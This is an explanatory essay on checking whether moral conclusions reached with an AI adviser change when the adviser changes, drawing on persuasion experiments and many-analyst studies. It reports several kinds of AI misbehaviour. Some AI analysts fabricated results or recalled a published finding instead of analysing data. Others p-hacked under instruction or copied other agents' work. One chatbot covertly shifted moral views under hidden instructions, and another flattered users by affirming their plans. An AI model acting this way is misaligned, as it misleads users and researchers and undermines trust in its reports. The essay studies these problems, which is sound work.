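# Testing whether moral conclusions survive a change of AI adviser

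## What the test is and why someone would run it

People increasingly talk through moral questions with AI systems, which can influence the conclusions they reach. To find out how much, a person can take the same question to a different system, or to the same system with different instructions or a reworded question, and compare the conclusions. If the conclusion changes with the system, the system influenced it, and the person has reason to reconsider it.

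Suppose a woman promised her father years ago that she would never move him to a care home. He now has dementia, and looking after him is wearing her out. After an hour with a chatbot, she is convinced that the promise no longer binds her, because neither of them could have foreseen how hard it would be to keep. She can reread every argument the chatbot made, but she can't see the ones it left out, or what she would have concluded if its first reply had focused on trust between parents and children instead of on her health. Her feeling that the reasons were good does not settle much either, since she might have felt the same way after an hour with another system that led her to the opposite view.

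### Terms

An *adviser* is an AI system that a person consults while thinking through a moral question. It consists of a model together with its instructions and settings, so two chatbots that run on the same model under different instructions count as two advisers. A *run* is one deliberation, from question to conclusion, with one adviser under one set of conditions. In a *rerun*, the person considers the same question again but changes something that should not affect the answer. This is often the adviser, but it can also be the *framing*, which is the wording, order and narration of the question, while the morally relevant facts stay the same.

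Chatbots rarely give the same reply twice, and people's thinking varies too, so two runs will often differ even when nobody has deliberately changed anything. This is *run-to-run variation*. A conclusion is *adviser-sensitive* if it changes with the adviser by more than run-to-run variation explains. It is *adviser-robust* if it stays the same, within a margin set beforehand, across the advisers tried. Suppose the daughter scores how strongly her promise still binds her, from 0 to 10. She arrives at 3 with the first adviser, 4 when she repeats the conversation with that adviser, and 8 with a second one. The gap between advisers is much larger than the gap between repeats, although so few runs provide only weak evidence that her conclusion is adviser-sensitive. If her scores varied more between repeats, she might be unable to classify her conclusion either way.

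The test draws on two older ideas, reflective equilibrium from moral philosophy and robustness analysis from the sciences. Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's judgments about particular cases fit their general principles, after the person has adjusted each to the other. The equilibrium is "wide" when the person has also considered rival theories and background beliefs. An AI adviser that supplies cases, principles and objections can affect which judgments and principles the person ends up with. Robustness analysis means checking whether different methods give the same result, because a result that appears with only one instrument may be an artifact of that instrument.

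No published study seems to have run the whole test on people's moral conclusions, so the evidence has to come from experiments on parts of the test and from close analogues.

### Whether advisers move moral judgments

The test matters only if AI advice can change people's moral views. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight mildly immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot had hidden instructions to lower the rating if it was above 5 and raise it if it was below. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs. Participants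 then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated the acts once more 14 to 16 days later.

When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 immediately and was 4.7 at the follow-up. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings in the neutral rounds hardly changed. Cohen's *d* measures a change relative to the spread of the scores, and values of 0.8 or more conventionally count as large. By this measure, the immediate shifts were 1.58 toward strictness and 0.74 toward leniency. At the follow-up, the shift toward leniency was 1.04, while the shift toward strictness is given as 2.07 in the paper's abstract and 2.27 in its results section.

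Some of the paper's stronger claims need discounting. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the difference between the immediate and later ratings was far from statistically significant. The comparison for stricter views rests on only 26 people. People who give an extreme rating once also tend to give a milder one next time, which could produce a similar shift because the chatbot's instructions always pointed toward the middle of the scale. The researchers report that supplementary analyses excluded this explanation. They infer that participants were unaware of the influence because participants found the persuading and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since someone can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the persuader. Most importantly, the study's chatbot was instructed to persuade, and the daughter's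 chatbot presumably was not.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments that come closer to swapping one adviser for another. The researchers built two advisers on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One followed deontological principles, on which some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other followed utilitarian principles, on which the best act is the one with the best overall consequences. Participants discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the two advisers, then gave their own verdict on each. In ten of the dilemmas a harmful act produced the better outcome, and in the other ten it did not. Someone who weighs only consequences will accept the harm in the first ten and reject it in the rest, while someone who holds to a rule against harm will reject it in all 20. Comparing the two sets let the researchers score each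 person's deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged a set of dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with either a deontological or a utilitarian adviser a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The two groups started out almost identical. After the conversations, those with the deontological adviser scored higher on deontological inclination than the other group (*d* = 0.90), and those with the utilitarian adviser scored higher on utilitarian inclination (*d* = 0.98). Two weeks later, the gaps had narrowed to 0.53 and 0.73 but remained significant.

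The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that had no adviser. All participants then rated 11 policy proposals, including mandatory vaccination and abortion freedom, that the advisers had not been set up to discuss. The deontological adviser raised people's deontological inclination, which in turn lowered their stated intention to vote for all 11 proposals. The utilitarian adviser also shifted people's inclinations, but Lyu and colleagues found no resulting change in their views on the policies. These policy effects were estimated through the measured inclination, so they are less direct evidence than a plain difference between groups. Neither experiment can show whose conclusions would have flipped, because no participant went through the dilemmas with both advisers. Because the effect persists, someone who repeats a deliberation with a second adviser the following week may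 still be influenced by the first.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found a contrasting result in an experiment with money at stake, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide in advance how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. Average donations were £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. People nonetheless rated the AI as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

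This is good evidence that an adviser can impress people without moving them on average, but it doesn't rule out an effect. The comparison between AI advice and no advice gives only weak support for "no difference", since the data were about 2.4 times as likely if the advice had no effect as if it had one. Averages can also hide large individual changes. Two people cut their donations by £96 and £73 after talking to the AI, and there were changes of similar size after human advice. The AI's instructions did not ask it to persuade, and it affirmed the user's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When the researchers put the donation question to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 queries. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.7, close to the human advisers' £35.9. So participants never received the answer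 the model gave when asked directly, because its suggestions shifted toward their own answers during the conversation.

An adviser instructed to persuade can evidently shift moral judgments, while an accommodating one may leave them unchanged or confirm them. People usually do not know which kind they are talking to. The daughter cannot look up how much influence her adviser has, so she would have to measure it.

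### Who proposed rerunning reflection

The question of whether moral reflection would reach the same conclusions under different conditions predates chatbots. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an extremely powerful AI should be given the goal of doing roughly what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be, but only insofar as this extrapolation "converges rather than diverges". He used the word *spread* for cases in which a person's extrapolated wishes become unpredictable. His example is Fred, a hunter-gatherer who would need years of education before he could write the code of a well-behaved AI. Depending on how Fred's life went, he would probably end up writing different AIs.

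Yudkowsky applied the same thought to the procedure itself. The programmers must choose some initial method for working out what people would want, and he suggested surveying the possible starting methods to see whether reasonable ones settle on different end points or all arrive at essentially the same one. This resembles swapping advisers, because the programmers' method would stand between humanity and its conclusions much as the chatbot stands between the daughter and hers. If the outcome is too chaotic to predict, he said, the young AI should leave the problem open or call a programmer rather than guess. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the restriction to what most people, extrapolated in this way, would predictably want in common.

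In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that such idealised reflection can settle what a person should value, because the order in which they learn things or read books might lead them to quite different values. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but will call it a discovery afterwards. Almost any process that installs new values can also install approval of the process, so approval afterwards is weak evidence that the process was good. The daughter's satisfaction with her hour of conversation is weak evidence for the same reason. Carlsmith thinks no hypothetical self can choose a person's values for them. If he is right, reruns can show the daughter that her conclusion depended on the adviser, but she still has to choose between the conclusions.

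A third source is the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity, once safe from extinction, would think carefully about what to do with its future. The encyclopedia entry *long reflection* lists a January 2018 interview about it with the philosopher William MacAskill. Toby Ord developed the idea in his book *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage quoted in the essay *For A Deep Reflection*. Ord hoped for the answer that people would converge on under an ideal process or, if there was none, the best conciliation between the remaining views. These proposals concern whole civilisations or simulated people, while the test applies their question to actual people and the advisers they already use.

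### Why a society would want the check

People who take moral questions to friends, priests and books draw on different sources, so disagreement between neighbours exposes some of the slant in the advice. A few AI systems with hundreds of millions of users would remove much of that protection. Neighbours could agree because they had used the same adviser, and their agreement would look like moral progress to an outsider. Lyu and colleagues warn of this sort of covert "moral engineering". In their second experiment, discussing moral dilemmas with the advisers affected people's voting intentions, so a citizen whose vote had shifted would have little reason to suspect that the conversation was the cause.

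Reliance on such advice may also grow. *AI for decision advice*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that if AI speeds up technological change, people may need AI advice to understand events at all, and those who rely on it most may gain outsized influence. The article compares answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in a set of high-stakes scenarios with the advice its author would hope for. The systems often went straight into a detailed analysis without enough context, and raised neglected ethical considerations less often than the author wanted. The comparison reflects one person's standard and is not a measurement. Still, it suggests a limit on reruns, because a consideration that all the popular advisers tend to omit is likely to be missing from every run.

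Rerunning a deliberation with another AI adviser gives a comparison from outside the first one. One could also try to build a safeguard into the adviser itself. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, examines advisers that adapt to a user's own values and would have difficulty telling a real change of values from a passing lapse. To protect users from "value hijacking", he wants the adviser to reason with them and confront them with gaps between their stated values and their conduct. That might well help, but the protection would depend on the system whose influence is in doubt. A public body could rerun a sample of deliberations, so that not every citizen would have to repeat their own.

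The steps of the test, in order, are these:

1. State the conclusion precisely, and decide how much it may move and still count as the same.
2. Choose what to vary: the adviser, its instructions or the framing.
3. Run the deliberation again, including some repeats with nothing changed.
4. Measure how far the conclusions differ, and compare that with run-to-run variation.
5. Work out what the agreement or disagreement means, given what the advisers have in common.
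6. Decide what to do with a conclusion that depends on the adviser.

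## Studies in which many analysts answer one question

Social scientists use *many-analyst studies* to measure how far a result depends on who worked it out. Independent analysts answer the same question from the same data, and the organisers compare their answers. The proposed test would make the same comparison between AI advisers. Many-analyst studies therefore give some idea of how much competent people disagree when they work separately, and of how to make the comparison fair.

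### How the studies work

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards, which expel a player from the match, to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The organisers obtained records of 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and of the 3,147 referees those players had played under during their careers. Two people who did not know the research question rated the players' skin tone from photographs. The organisers then advertised the project online, and 29 teams with a total of 61 analysts completed it.

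Each team decided for itself how to answer the question, including whether to adjust for a player's league or for some referees giving more red cards than others. After a first round of analysis, the teams evaluated one another's methods, revised their own work and debated the results. The project took about 20 months.

The teams expressed their results as odds ratios, meaning the odds of a red card for dark-skinned players divided by the odds for light-skinned players. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference against dark-skinned players, and nine found no significant relationship. The 29 analyses used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs, nor their expertise, nor their colleagues' ratings of their work explained much of the variation.

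The split of 20 to 9 can make the disagreement look sharper than it was, because two teams with nearly the same estimate can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The daughter who is reconsidering her promise would lose information in the same way if she noted whether the promise still binds her but not how strongly.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams, 161 researchers in all, the same survey data from many countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for government social policies. The teams' results ranged from large negative to large positive effects. The organisers had recorded every step of each team's work because they expected the teams' choices to account for most of the disagreement, but the choices explained very little. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026)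 puts the unexplained share of the variation at 95.2%. Breznau and colleagues suggest that many tiny decisions can add up and interact, so that honest and skilled researchers reach very different results. If advisers differ in the same way, two of them may lead the daughter to different conclusions without her being able to name the reply that made the difference.

In *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), the largest of these studies, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues had 164 finance teams test the same hypotheses on the same data. A standard error measures the uncertainty in an estimate that comes from using a sample. The researchers called the additional uncertainty that comes from differences between research teams *nonstandard errors*. These errors were sizable, but they were smaller for work that was more reproducible or that reviewers rated more highly, and they shrank when the organisers added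 rounds of peer review. The participants also underestimated them, which suggests that people who understand their own method well can misjudge how differently others would handle the problem.

The pattern also appears outside social science. The review *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a study in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans. No two teams prepared the scans in the same way, and their conclusions varied.

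### Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

Many-analyst studies take a lot of work. According to Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, the finance project took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work. A single team can explore the same kind of uncertainty with a *multiverse analysis*, which Steegen and colleagues introduced in 2016. The researchers list the decisions they face, often called *forks*, and the defensible options at each, then run every combination and report all the results. For example, an analyst of the soccer data might consider four sets of control variables, three ways of treating players whose skin tone is neither dark nor light, and two ways of calculating the statistical uncertainty, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 analyses.

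The number of estimates grows quickly, and a list of several hundred is hard to read. In 2020 Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson proposed presenting them as a *specification curve*, where a specification is one complete set of choices. Researchers using this method first discard any specification that is not a justified test of the question, is not statistically valid or duplicates another. They run the rest, sort the estimates from smallest to largest, and plot them with their margins of error. Under the plot they mark the options behind each estimate, which shows, for instance, whether all the negative estimates share one set of control variables. Finally, they test the curve as a whole by estimating how often results like these would appear if there were no effect.

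Gao and Xiao had AI agents draw such a curve for a published study of a policy that took effect on a single date. The 216 specifications combined different definitions of the sample and the outcome with several technical settings. All 216 estimates were positive, but only 30% of the distinct ones were statistically significant individually. To test the curve as a whole, the agents recalculated it as though the policy had begun on 172 other dates, and the median estimate for the true date stood out from those for the false dates (*p* = 0.035). This result was less secure because it was not significant with the false dates the agents had first used, and another AI model rejected this type of test altogether.

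A multiverse analysis covers only the options its designers thought of, and it counts each specification once, however similar it is to others. A many-analyst study can reveal choices that nobody planned for, but only if one of the analysts makes them.

### AI systems as the analysts

AI agents that can write and run code have made both methods much cheaper. They also make the methods more like the proposed test, because researchers can change the model or its instructions while holding everything else fixed.

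Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used the soccer data, data from a randomised trial of AI tools for programmers, and American election surveys. Each AI analyst received one dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and made all the other decisions itself. The researchers used four models, each with five personas, which are roles or outlooks set by the instructions. One persona was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, and one described it as implausible. A fourth told the analyst to look for supporting results within conventional practice, and the fifth encouraged *p-hacking*, which means trying one analysis after another until one gives the desired result.

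A separate AI system then audited the full record of each run, including the code and its output. The researchers added the audit because, in pilot runs, some analysts invented results and others recalled the published soccer finding instead of analysing the data. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. The auditor rejected 21% to 23% of runs by each of the neutral, "plausible" and "implausible" personas, but 53% and 57% of runs by the two personas that sought confirmation.

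Personas that were more eager to confirm the hypothesis declared it supported in a larger share of runs. The gap between the most sceptical persona and the most confirmation-seeking one was 34 percentage points in the election surveys and 66 in the programming trial. The audit narrowed the gap but did not close it. Most of the gap came from the instruction to search for support, since calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference. The auditor was the same model as one of the four analysts, so it may have missed mistakes that it tends to make itself.

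Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving AI agents a belief can be enough to shift their estimates. They gave agents one of two opposing beliefs on each of four questions, such as whether coffee is good for health, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. On the question about immigration and welfare, the two camps' average estimates differed by 0.020. The gap among 42 human teams with declared views on immigration was 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real link between immigration and attitudes. These are gaps between the camps' averages, so they are compatible with Silberzahn and colleagues' finding that prior beliefs explain little of the spread between individual teams.

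The two AI studies may differ on how much belief affects results because Miao and colleagues gave their agents more room to act on it. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and chose one of the 100 for its report. The two camps got nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap widened as the agents decided what to try next, and again when they chose what to report. In a long conversation with an adviser, each reply similarly influences what the person considers next. Two advisers might therefore give almost the same first answer and still lead someone to different conclusions, and a rerun that compared only their first answers would miss this.

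Review did little to expose the slant. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Human experts checked 40 reports, and a majority passed 31 of them, although the experts often disagreed with one another. The reviewers saw about as much detail as a published paper provides, so they could judge the chosen analysis but not the 99 that the agent had left out.

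To expose this sort of selection, Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value*. They had agents with favourable, hostile and neutral beliefs analyse the immigration data, and kept the 4,392 analyses that passed review. A reported result's m-value is twice the share of these analyses with results at least as low, or twice the share with results at least as high, whichever is smaller. If 30 of 2,000 analyses gave a result at least as low as the reported one, its m-value would be 2 × 30/2,000 = 0.03. A small m-value means that few acceptable analyses gave so extreme a result. By this measure, 13.5% of the human results lay in the most extreme 5% of the agents' accepted analyses.

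Miao and colleagues read this excess as a sign of selective reporting, but that follows only if the agents' analyses are a fair sample of what a reasonable human might do. About 20% of the human specifications used methods that did not appear in the agents' analyses. Gao and Xiao found a larger omission when they gave 150 agents six hypotheses about financial markets, following the design of Menkveld and colleagues. All 150 fitted a trend line, and none took the approach that 58% of the human teams had taken. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. Even so, a result can look extreme, or robust, because the AI analysts all neglect the same alternative.

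The agents in this experiment still disagreed with one another, and much of the disagreement depended on which model they ran on. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one family of statistics, and every agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 chose another. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Another 35 agents running on OpenAI models almost all counted shares. Someone who reran the analysis many times on OpenAI's models would have found consistent results, but that consistency disappears when another company's models do the analysis.

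Gao and Xiao then let the agents learn from one another. Written reviews by other AI agents led 42% of the agents to change a measure but left the spread of results almost unchanged, whereas peer review had reduced the spread among Menkveld and colleagues' human teams. After the agents saw the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80% to 99% within the groups of measures on which they converged. Imitation seems to explain this better than argument does. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. In early trials, before the researchers isolated the agents from one another, some agents found and copied others' work. A chatbot that can read a user's earlier conversations might produce false agreement in a similar way, so a person who reruns a deliberation should make sure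 the chatbot cannot access the earlier conclusion.

ForkSCOPE, a system built by Balaji and colleagues, extracts analysts' decisions from their code and reports instead of working from a list drawn up in advance. Applied to 204 AI and 19 human analyses of the soccer data, it identified 317 decision points, or forks. Only 17 were "pivotal", meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and the analysts were split over what to do. When Bertran and colleagues sorted the decisions in these AI analyses into a fixed set of categories, about a third did not fit, so a list drawn up in advance would have missed many decisions. About 7% to 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report.

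### Objections to many-analyst studies

Analysts who reach different results may have answered different questions. Engzell (2023) makes this objection to the immigration study in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*. The data contained two measures of immigration, or four with alternative sources, and six measures of support for social policy, including healthcare, pensions and housing. If immigration reduced support for unemployment benefits but not for pensions, two teams could report opposite results and both be right. Engzell thinks it would be "overwrought" to conclude from the study that social science cannot be trusted.

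In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agree that researchers should specify hypotheses carefully. But they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science rather than find the best test of the hypothesis. In that situation, researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. That is a fair defence of the design, though it means that some of the measured disagreement is about what the hypothesis means rather than about the facts.

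In the AI studies, vague questions account for some of the disagreement but not all of it. Gao and Xiao's Claude and OpenAI agents agreed almost exactly when the meaning of a market measure was clear. For example, both groups' median estimate was that the difference between the prices at which traders offer to buy and to sell fell by 6.2% a year. But Bertran and colleagues found wide disagreement even though they had fixed the quantity to estimate, and Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps between opposing camps when they did the same.

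Another objection, made by Del Giudice and Gangestad and summarised by Balaji and colleagues, is that most multiverse analyses never justify treating their alternatives as equally good. A large set of arbitrary analyses then becomes an analytic "black hole". The usual answer is to screen the analyses, and in 2025 Heyman and colleagues suggested that independent raters should judge which options are equivalent.

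But the screening standard is also a choice. Gao and Xiao had agents assess ten published studies. For one study, none of the 180 specifications supported the original conclusion under the significance test picked by their screening agent, but 38% did under a different test picked by a second AI model. In such a case, it is more honest to report the outcome under both standards than to defend one.

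A result can survive many analyses and still be false. In another of the ten studies, 91 of 192 specifications supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the supposed cause had occurred, so they had probably all picked up some earlier difference between the groups. Failing in most specifications doesn't make a conclusion false either, because the data may be too sparse to establish anything.

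### What carries over to moral questions

Organisers of many-analyst studies give every team the same question, but identical wording may not be enough, as Engzell's objection shows. The daughter's question could mean "Would it be wrong to move my father?" or "Would I owe him an apology if I did?" She could answer no to the first and yes to the second, so a change of adviser might seem to reverse her view when it only changed which question she was answering. She needs to decide which question she means before the first run.

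The analysts must also work independently. In a many-analyst study, different people do the analyses. Keeping AI advisers apart is fairly easy, but the daughter takes part in every run, so the first adviser may still be influencing her during the second.

Validity screening is harder to carry over. The daughter can reasonably discard a run in which the adviser invented a fact about dementia care, misread the question or refused to discuss it. She should not discard one because its conclusion seems heartless, since she would then be measuring her own prior view. ForkSCOPE shows reviewers which decisions affect the results but not in which direction, so they judge each option without knowing whether it favours the answer they want. A friend could similarly check the daughter's conversations for errors with the conclusions removed. She should also record all the runs, including any she discards,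 because with six runs she could mention only the one she likes.

All 29 teams in the soccer study worked from the same dataset, and an auditor could check their claims against it. Moral deliberation has no equivalent dataset. The daughter can give each adviser the same description of her father's situation, but much of what matters comes from the adviser, which may or may not bring up her health, her father's fear of strangers or what her siblings could do. When two advisers lead her to different conclusions, part of the reason may be that she considered different material with each.

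Moral questions also have no agreed quantity to estimate. The median of 29 estimates is a reasonable guess at how much more often, if at all, dark-skinned players receive red cards. It is far less clear what the median of six verdicts on a promise would estimate, since philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts for the verdicts to approximate. The daughter's score from 0 to 10 records her own judgment, so a spread of scores shows how unstable that judgment is but not how far it is from the truth. Researchers have begun to adapt multiverse analysis to open-ended questions by varying concepts instead of statistical choices.

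An analyst's beliefs are a nuisance in a many-analyst study, and Silberzahn and colleagues measured them to see whether they had distorted the results. But the daughter's love for her father and the importance she places on keeping her word are part of what she is reasoning from. Two people could properly reach different conclusions about the same promise, so the test has to compare each person's runs with their own other runs, not with a stranger's. Even that comparison assumes that the daughter starts each run with the same values. If the first adviser has changed how much promises matter to her, she is like an analyst whose data change every time she analyses them.

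## Stating the moral conclusion and the choices behind it

Before the first run, a person should write down exactly what they are asking and how they will record the answer. The daughter's question depends on many things only she knows about her father, so a question about public policy makes a simpler example.

### The choices inside a question

In an invented example, a hospital has 10 free ventilators and 30 patients who will die within days without one. It can give the ventilators to the 10 patients who would probably live longest if treated, or draw lots among all 30. A member of the hospital's ethics committee has to recommend one of these policies and plans to discuss the choice with several AI advisers. His first draft of the question is "Is it fairer to choose the patients likely to live longest, or to draw lots?"

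An adviser can't answer this without making some choices of its own, and it may not mention them. "Fair" could mean that every patient gets an equal chance, or that the hospital saves as many years of life as possible. The answer may also depend on a fact that the draft leaves out, which is how well doctors can predict survival. And the draft doesn't say whether the interests of patients who will arrive next week count. With two options for each choice, the possibilities look like this:

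```
Choose the patients likely to live longest, or draw lots?
|
+-- "Fair" means an equal chance for every patient
|   +-- Only current patients count ....... 1. Draw lots
|   +-- Later patients count too .......... 2. Draw lots, and draw again
|                                              as ventilators become free
|
+-- "Fair" means saving the most years of life
    +-- Doctors can predict survival
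    |   +-- Only current patients count ... 3. Choose those likely to
    |   |                                      live longest
    |   +-- Later patients count too ...... 4. Choose those who gain the most
    |                                          years per day on a ventilator
    |
    +-- Doctors can only guess ............ 5. Draw lots
```

Three choices with two options each would make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths if every choice always mattered. But someone who wants equal chances has no use for survival predictions, which removes two paths. If doctors can only guess who will live longest, trying to pick those patients is pointless whether or not later patients count, which removes one more path and leaves five.

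Three of the five paths end in drawing lots, but that is no argument for drawing lots, because splitting one of those paths in two would raise the count without adding any reason. The fourth path is more informative because it leads to a policy the hospital was not considering. For example, one patient might live 30 more years but need a ventilator for a month, while two others could use it for two weeks each and gain 20 years apiece. An adviser would have grounds to reject both of the committee member's options if it counted later patients, but not if it ignored them.

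He can settle each choice in the question or leave it open. It makes sense to settle the facts, since two advisers that assume different facts may give different answers without disagreeing morally, but his conclusion then holds only if the facts are as he described them. He should leave the moral choices open, because the advisers may influence him largely through how they lead him to understand "fair", and a question that defined the word would hide that influence.

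So he adds that doctors can predict survival reasonably well and that every patient would need a ventilator for about two weeks. He also assumes the hospital will neither keep ventilators in reserve nor take one patient off a ventilator to make room for another. Four paths remain, two for each policy, and on this small tree the answer depends only on what "fair" means. The real question is more complicated because he might think fairness requires giving priority to people who have had the least life so far, which would add another branch, or he might give some weight to both equal chances and years of life.

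### Mapping the choices with an AI system

Drawing such a tree by hand works only for the choices a person has already noticed. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang et al., 2026) describes a system that draws much larger trees. The system applies an idea from multiverse analysis in statistics to questions that have no agreed method for answering them. In an imagined example, a user asks a chatbot whether we should fear death. The chatbot replies that fearing death is natural but not useful, which answers a narrower question than the one asked.

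The system presents each decision as a question with several options. Each choice commits the user to an assumption, a framing or a value and leads to the next decision, until the path ends in an answer. Users can go back and choose differently, or start from an answer and trace the decisions that led to it. The system's trees for philosophical questions averaged 60 decisions and 140 answers.

Behind each option is a written instruction, called a step, that sets out how the reasoning should continue. Users see the options but not the steps. One AI agent generates the tree, another checks it, and a third repairs whatever fails. The checks test whether:

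- each step has a clear result, so that two reasonable people who followed it would end up in roughly the same place;
- each step does what its option describes and nothing more;
- the options at a decision differ from one another;
- no option contradicts a choice the user has already made;
- no reasonable option is missing;
- each question follows naturally from the ones before it.

In the ventilator tree, the second check would catch an option worded "every patient deserves an equal chance" if its step also assumed that doctors' predictions were unreliable. Anyone who chose that option would unknowingly accept a claim about medicine. Fixing one problem can also create another. For example, making a vague step more precise can make it do more than its option describes.

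What counts as a reasonable option depends on the field, so Ye and colleagues calibrated the system with a philosophy professor, an AI alignment researcher and a poet. They talked repeatedly with each expert about what good reasoning in the field looks like, and turned the answers into written principles and a worked example. After calibration, the checks matched the expert's verdict on 91% of held-out test cases. But each field had only one expert, and another philosopher might have wanted different questions in the tree.

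Ye and colleagues then tried the system on 15 students, five in each field. The philosophy students each chose a question and told a researcher their view before using any AI. They developed a position with ChatGPT for up to 20 minutes and wrote a short essay, then explored a tree for their question and revised the essay. One reversed their answer, two kept their answer but changed a definition or conclusion, one reorganised the essay around different readings of the question, and one added open questions at the end. The alignment students decided how an AI assistant should answer a controversial request. They ranked four sample answers and then worked through a tree, after which two of the five changed their view of the ideal answer. The poetry students gathered material for a poem. Four said they had learned something from the tree, but none said they had learned anything about poetry from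 ChatGPT.

These results suggest that a map of the choices can bring up considerations that an ordinary conversation leaves out. They are only weak evidence that the map was responsible, because everyone used the ordinary method first, and some of the revisions might have come from thinking for longer. Much of the evidence also comes from the students' own accounts. Ye and colleagues did not test whether the revised answers were better, or whether two advisers would have led a student to different answers.

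Another drawback of the system, for someone who wants to measure an adviser's influence, is that it is itself an adviser. The generating, checking and repairing agents all ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the check for missing options may overlook whatever the generating agent overlooked. One philosophy student worried that "I was abdicating my inquiry to the structure that I was subjected to", though they thought the tree had helped in the end. The committee member should therefore record his own view before looking at any AI-generated map. If he uses one, he could ask a second company's model for another map and combine the two.

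### What to record

With the question settled, the committee member's record might look like this:

| What to write down | The ventilator example |
|---|---|
| The exact question | A hospital has 10 free ventilators and 30 patients who will die within days without one. Doctors can predict reasonably well how long each would live if treated. Every patient would need a ventilator for about two weeks. The hospital will not keep any in reserve or take one patient off a ventilator to make room for another. Is it fairer to give the ventilators to the 10 patients likely to live longest, or to draw lots among all 30? |
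| The verdict scale | 0 = drawing lots is clearly fairer; 5 = the two are equally fair; 10 = choosing those likely to live longest is clearly fairer |
| Confidence | 0% to 100%, separate from the verdict |
| Reasons and principles | The considerations that moved the score, in his own words, and the one whose loss would change it most |
| The view before advice | Verdict 6, confidence 60%, because saving more years of life seems to matter more |
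| The margin | Two runs agree if their verdicts differ by 2 points or less |

Confidence needs its own entry because a verdict of 5 could come from someone who is sure that the two policies are equally fair or from someone who has no idea which is fairer. Confidence can also change separately from the verdict. In Ye and colleagues' alignment group, three students became more confident after working through the tree and two became less confident. One of those two said that "the fact that I've gotten more clarity makes me less confident."

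The committee member needs a record of his earlier view to tell which of the two advisers changed it. Suppose he ends at 9 with one adviser and 6 with the other. If he started at 6, only the first adviser changed his view, and if he started at 9, only the second did. Writing his view down also keeps him from misremembering it once he has changed his mind.

He can set the margin by asking how far his verdict would have to move before he recommended something different to the committee. He has to do this before the first rerun, since afterwards he could pick whichever margin made his conclusion look stable. The margin is only the size of difference that matters to him, so he still needs repeats to measure run-to-run variation. Even within a 2-point margin, a move from 6 to 4 changes which policy he prefers, and he should report it as a nearly even verdict that changed sides.

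### Agreement on the verdict and agreement on the reasons

Two runs have *verdict agreement* if their verdicts differ by no more than the margin. They have *reason agreement* if the verdicts rest on the same main considerations. Either can occur without the other. Suppose the committee member ends one run at 2 because every patient deserves an equal chance, and another at 2 because the adviser persuaded him that ranking patients by survival would lead the public to see disabled people as worth less. Evidence that it would not have this effect would undermine the second conclusion but not the first. The two reasons might also lead him to different verdicts on another question, such as whether to draw lots for organ transplants.

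A well-known example is the commission that the US Congress set up in the 1970s to recommend rules for research on human subjects. Albert Jonsen was a member, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked on its staff. They later wrote *The Abuse of Casuistry*, a defense of casuistry, the practice of judging hard cases by comparing them with clear ones. By their account, the members agreed on what to recommend, but "the one thing they could not agree on was why they agreed about it."

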